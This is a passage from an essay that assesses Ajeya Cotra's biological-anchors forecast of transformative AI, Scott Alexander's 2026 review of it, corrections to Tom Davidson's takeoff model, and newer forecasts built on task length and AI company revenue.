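Growth probably can't continue at that rate until 2034. Passing the long-horizon median that year would take a training run of about 3e31 FLOP, roughly 60,000 times Grok 4's, even after nearly nine more years of better algorithms. John Crox, whose 2025 comparison of forecast and actual growth rates is the source of the 10.7x figure, expected energy supply to become a serious constraint at around 1e29 FLOP and communication delays inside data centres at around 1e31. But if developers did pass the long-horizon median and still had no transformative model, it would be hard to keep treating compute as the main obstacle.

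### Alexander's review of the forecast

Cotra's median date now looks late to many forecasters, whose estimates mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. In a February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander thought she had been right about most of the hard questions, including whether progress would continue to come from more compute. He thought her main error was underestimating how fast effective compute would grow. He put the growth at 10.7x a year, while she had expected 3.6x.

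On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply, her underestimate of algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the error. She assumed progress of 1.3x a year, but the actual rate was 3x, and over ten years that difference compounds to a factor of about 4,000.

Cotra said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match an early network called AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7x a year. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, with the compute requirement halving every two to three years. This adjustment explains about a third of the gap between 1.3x and 3x, and the rest comes from the image-classifier result. Alexander argues that the image-classifier figure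 was low because matching AlexNet was by then an easy task with little room left for improvement, and that progress is faster on the hardest tasks.

Cotra made her adjustment because researchers can work directly on improving a benchmark score, but not on improving a transformative model that nobody has trained. This is still a good reason. Language models have progressed by 3x a year, which shows that she was wrong about their rate of progress, but the rate for a transformative model is still unknown.

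Cotra forecast spending much better than she forecast how much compute AI would need. Moravec was also better at forecasting the supply of compute than the amount AI would need. As of 2020, the most expensive training run had cost over $1 million. Cotra extended the trend to $1 billion by 2025, which Alexander thought in 2022 was starting to sound absurd. A group of forecasters considered the same question that summer, and even their high-end estimate for 2025 was only about $70 million. Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train in 2025.

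In 2022, within two years of the original report, she moved her median twelve years earlier, to about 2040, even though she had become slightly less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025. Alexander assumed that she had moved it earlier again by 2026. The size of the first shift suggests that the anchors never constrained the date very tightly.

The original calculation also gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by the median date that Alexander considered current in 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had complained that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain rates. A range for algorithmic progress would have given early dates more probability. In 2022, Alexander changed several inputs at once, including the weights on the anchors and the rate of algorithmic progress,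 and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This made the model look less sensitive to its inputs than it was, because some of his changes moved the date earlier and others moved it later, so they partly cancelled out.

### Crox's correction to Davidson's model

Alexander's strongest evidence that the method was sound is that it gives a plausible date with corrected inputs. The correction used Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, published for Open Philanthropy. Davidson also assumed that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020. He defined AGI as AI that could readily do essentially all cognitive tasks.

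He added a feedback loop in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks as effective compute rises, including tasks in AI research, and this speeds up further progress. An important input is how much more effective compute AI needs to do all tasks than to do 20% of them. His central estimate was 4 orders of magnitude. With its original settings, the model put full automation of the economy at about 2040.

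Alexander's review attributes Crox's updated date of about 2030 to Epoch AI's newer growth rates, but Crox also changed the amount of compute required. Davidson had set it at 1e36 FLOP with the algorithms of 2022. Crox instead assumed that the best models of late 2024, which he put at about 1e27 effective FLOP, could already automate 2.5% of AI research. Using Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes about 6 orders of magnitude, he arrived at a requirement of only 2e32. He gave the effect of each change separately:

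| Settings | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original | about 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The often-quoted 2030 is Crox's average across more and less optimistic scenarios. Correcting the growth rates therefore accounts for only about half of the shift from 2040. The rest comes from replacing the brain-based requirement with a judgement about what current models can do. Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with data and thought anything from 1% to 10% was possible. His most aggressive scenario, which started from 10%, had AI automating all tasks by the end of 2026, and that already looks wrong.

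### The dispute over the compute requirement

One critic of Alexander's review argued that he had praised Cotra for the easy parts, such as extending trends in spending and chip prices. The critic thought she had seriously misjudged the hard part, which was estimating how much compute a transformative model needs. Later forecasters who admired her framework had kept the growth model and dropped the biological anchors.

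Crox's separate results support the critic on how much the compute requirement matters. So does Kokotajlo, who has said that Cotra's model gives a median of about 2030 if he replaces only her distribution for the requirement with one he finds reasonable. But it is too early to say her requirement was wrong, because nobody has trained a transformative model and several of her anchors still exceed the effective compute of any run with a public estimate.

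The critic's more basic complaint was that multiplying rough guesses fails when one of them has no real connection with the quantity being estimated. Otherwise, random errors partly cancel, so the product of five guesses, each typically off by a factor of 2, is typically off by less than a factor of 5. This is why rough estimates of ordinary things, such as the number of car dealerships in a country, can work well. The critic thought the evolution anchor was a guess with no such connection. Most of its computation comes from nematode worms, whose nervous systems have little to do with how researchers will build AI.

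Alexander defended the mixture of anchors by arguing that the extreme ones cancel out, so keeping only the middle one barely changes the forecast date. That is true of the calculation, but it gives no independent reason to trust the middle anchor.

Alexander and the critic also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had been right. Yudkowsky had expected AI earlier than Cotra did, partly because researchers might find a new approach that her model couldn't represent. Alexander thought no such shift had happened by 2026, while the critic thought reasoning models were one, because they let developers improve performance with less extra training compute. OpenAI's decision to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 fits the critic's account. But reasoning models are still language models trained in largely the same way, and the extra computation they use when answering can become expensive.

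Yudkowsky's forecast is hard to score. He gave no full probability distribution, said only that his behaviour suggested a median well before 2050, and offered a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030. The consensus among forecasters has moved in his direction, but the outcome is not yet known.

### Effective compute as a common unit

Cotra's framework treats better algorithms as equivalent to more compute, and Alexander counts the success of this idea as one of her main achievements. Without a common unit like this, the only way to compare GPT-3 with Grok 4 would be to list what each can do.

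Yudkowsky tried to show that the unit does not work over longer periods. If the compute needed for a task halves every two to three years, algorithms became roughly 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. A developer using 2006 methods and 50 times the compute should then have been able to match any AI system of 2021. This is very hard to believe, because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers.

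The chess programs that Christiano discussed in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay show that the measured gain from better software depends on the level of play used for comparison. Fritz won the world computer chess championship in 1995. A program from about 20 years later could have won the same event with about a fiftieth of the computing power, a much smaller gain than the one from better hardware over those two decades. But the old software basically can't match the best programs of 2015 with any realistic amount of computing power, so the gain from software is enormous when measured at that level of play.

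Mark Xu suggested that adding compute helps each algorithm only within a certain range. A new algorithm may save only a little compute within the old one's range, but it continues to improve beyond the point where the old one stops. This fits the finding that the advantage of transformers over older networks grows with compute.

Effective compute is therefore most reliable for comparing models a few years apart that use similar methods, on tasks both can do. It is much less reliable for expressing a future transformative model's training compute in 2020 terms, which a test of Cotra's anchors would require.

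### A transformative model in 2029

Suppose a developer trains a transformative model in 2029 with 1e29 FLOP, roughly what growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would allow. To compare it with Cotra's anchors, someone has to estimate how much compute the same model would have taken with 2020 methods:

requirement in 2020 terms = 1e29 × (yearly gain)^9

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Gain over nine years | Requirement in 2020 terms | Nearest of Cotra's medians |
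|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 11 | about 1e30 | short-horizon neural network, 1e31 |
| 3x | 20,000 | about 2e33 | genome, 3e33 |
| 6x | 10 million | about 1e36 | medium-horizon neural network, 3e34 |

The verdict would be different using the rounder figures in Alexander's 2022 summary, which gives 1e30, 1e33 and 1e36 for the short, medium and long horizons. Each row of the table would then match a different neural network anchor almost exactly, so a single training run could be counted as a success for all three.

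The starting date also matters because Cotra's requirement for 2020 already allowed for two to five years of new methods. At 3x a year, leaving out five years of gains reduces the result from 2e33 to 8e30, close to the short-horizon median. At 6x a year, leaving out two years reduces it from 1e36 to about 3e34, which is the medium-horizon median.

Even the lifetime hypothesis would remain possible under some of these conversions, because about a tenth of the normal curve used earlier to approximate its distribution lies above 2e33 FLOP.

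If transformative AI were trained in 2029, Cotra's median date would prove more than 20 years too late, and researchers would know an amount of compute that was enough with 2029 methods. They still wouldn't know which biological quantity, if any, was the right one to forecast from. To find out, they would have to measure how efficiently 2020 methods learn the same abilities, and nobody could afford that experiment at 2e33 FLOP.

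### Forecasts from task length and revenue

Forecasters now mostly try to avoid this problem by extending a trend in what AI systems can do. The AI Futures Project's model uses METR's measurements of time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of programming task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. The project's forecasters extend this trend and guess how long a horizon an AI would need to replace all the programmers at an AI company. They call such an AI an Automated Coder. The model then allows for slower growth in compute and in the number of researchers, for AI speeding up its own development, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before.

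This approach has an advantage over brain anchors because it extrapolates from measurements of AI systems and needs no conversion from neurons to chips. But forecasters still have to choose a threshold. Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't know whether completing month-long tasks 80% of the time would be enough, or whether the horizon would have to reach 100 years.

Those two thresholds differ by a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings. That takes about three and a half years if the horizon doubles every four months, and nearly five if it doubles every five and a half months. Cotra's anchors were much further apart. Her lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOP and her evolution median of 1e41 differ by 17 orders of magnitude, which would take about 17 years to cover at growth of 10.7x a year and about 31 years at the 3.6x she expected. Task-length forecasts also depend on choosing the right threshold, but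 a mistake shifts the forecast by fewer years.

Other modelling choices can move the date by as much. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, an Automated Coder arrives in 2029 if doublings become faster over time and in 2034 if they don't. With steady doublings every four months, as in the more recent trend, it arrives in 2030. The AI Futures Project's median for a similar milestone moved from 2027 or 2028 to about 2032 between two versions of its model in 2025, mainly because the forecasters changed how they modelled AI's contribution to research.

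The threshold can also move as forecasters see new models. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their dates forward by about a year and a half in April 2026, partly because time horizons were growing faster. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how capable an Automated Coder would have to be because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. This was a reasonable response to new evidence, but it shows that the threshold still depends on judgement. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had been more cautious from the start, moved its own date only from 2032 to 2031.

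An Automated Coder would also fall well short of Cotra's transformative model. METR's tasks come from programming and similar work, where a model can often check its own results. Among the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, models did no worse on those that took people longer, so task length may be a poor measure of progress towards doing most jobs.

Revenue is closer to Cotra's definition, which is about the economy. The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimate that the leading AI companies' combined revenue was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and growing 4.1x a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters don't know how much revenue would indicate AGI, but at this growth rate a tenfold error in the threshold would change the date by only about 20 months. Assuming steady growth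 is the greater weakness, because every earlier industry that grew this fast eventually levelled off.

Kokotajlo would prefer to extrapolate the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers, if someone measured it carefully every six months. He could then estimate when every engineer would work ten times as fast. He would still have to guess how much faster programming must become before AI is also good at choosing which experiments to run, but he would be more comfortable with that guess than with picking a task length.
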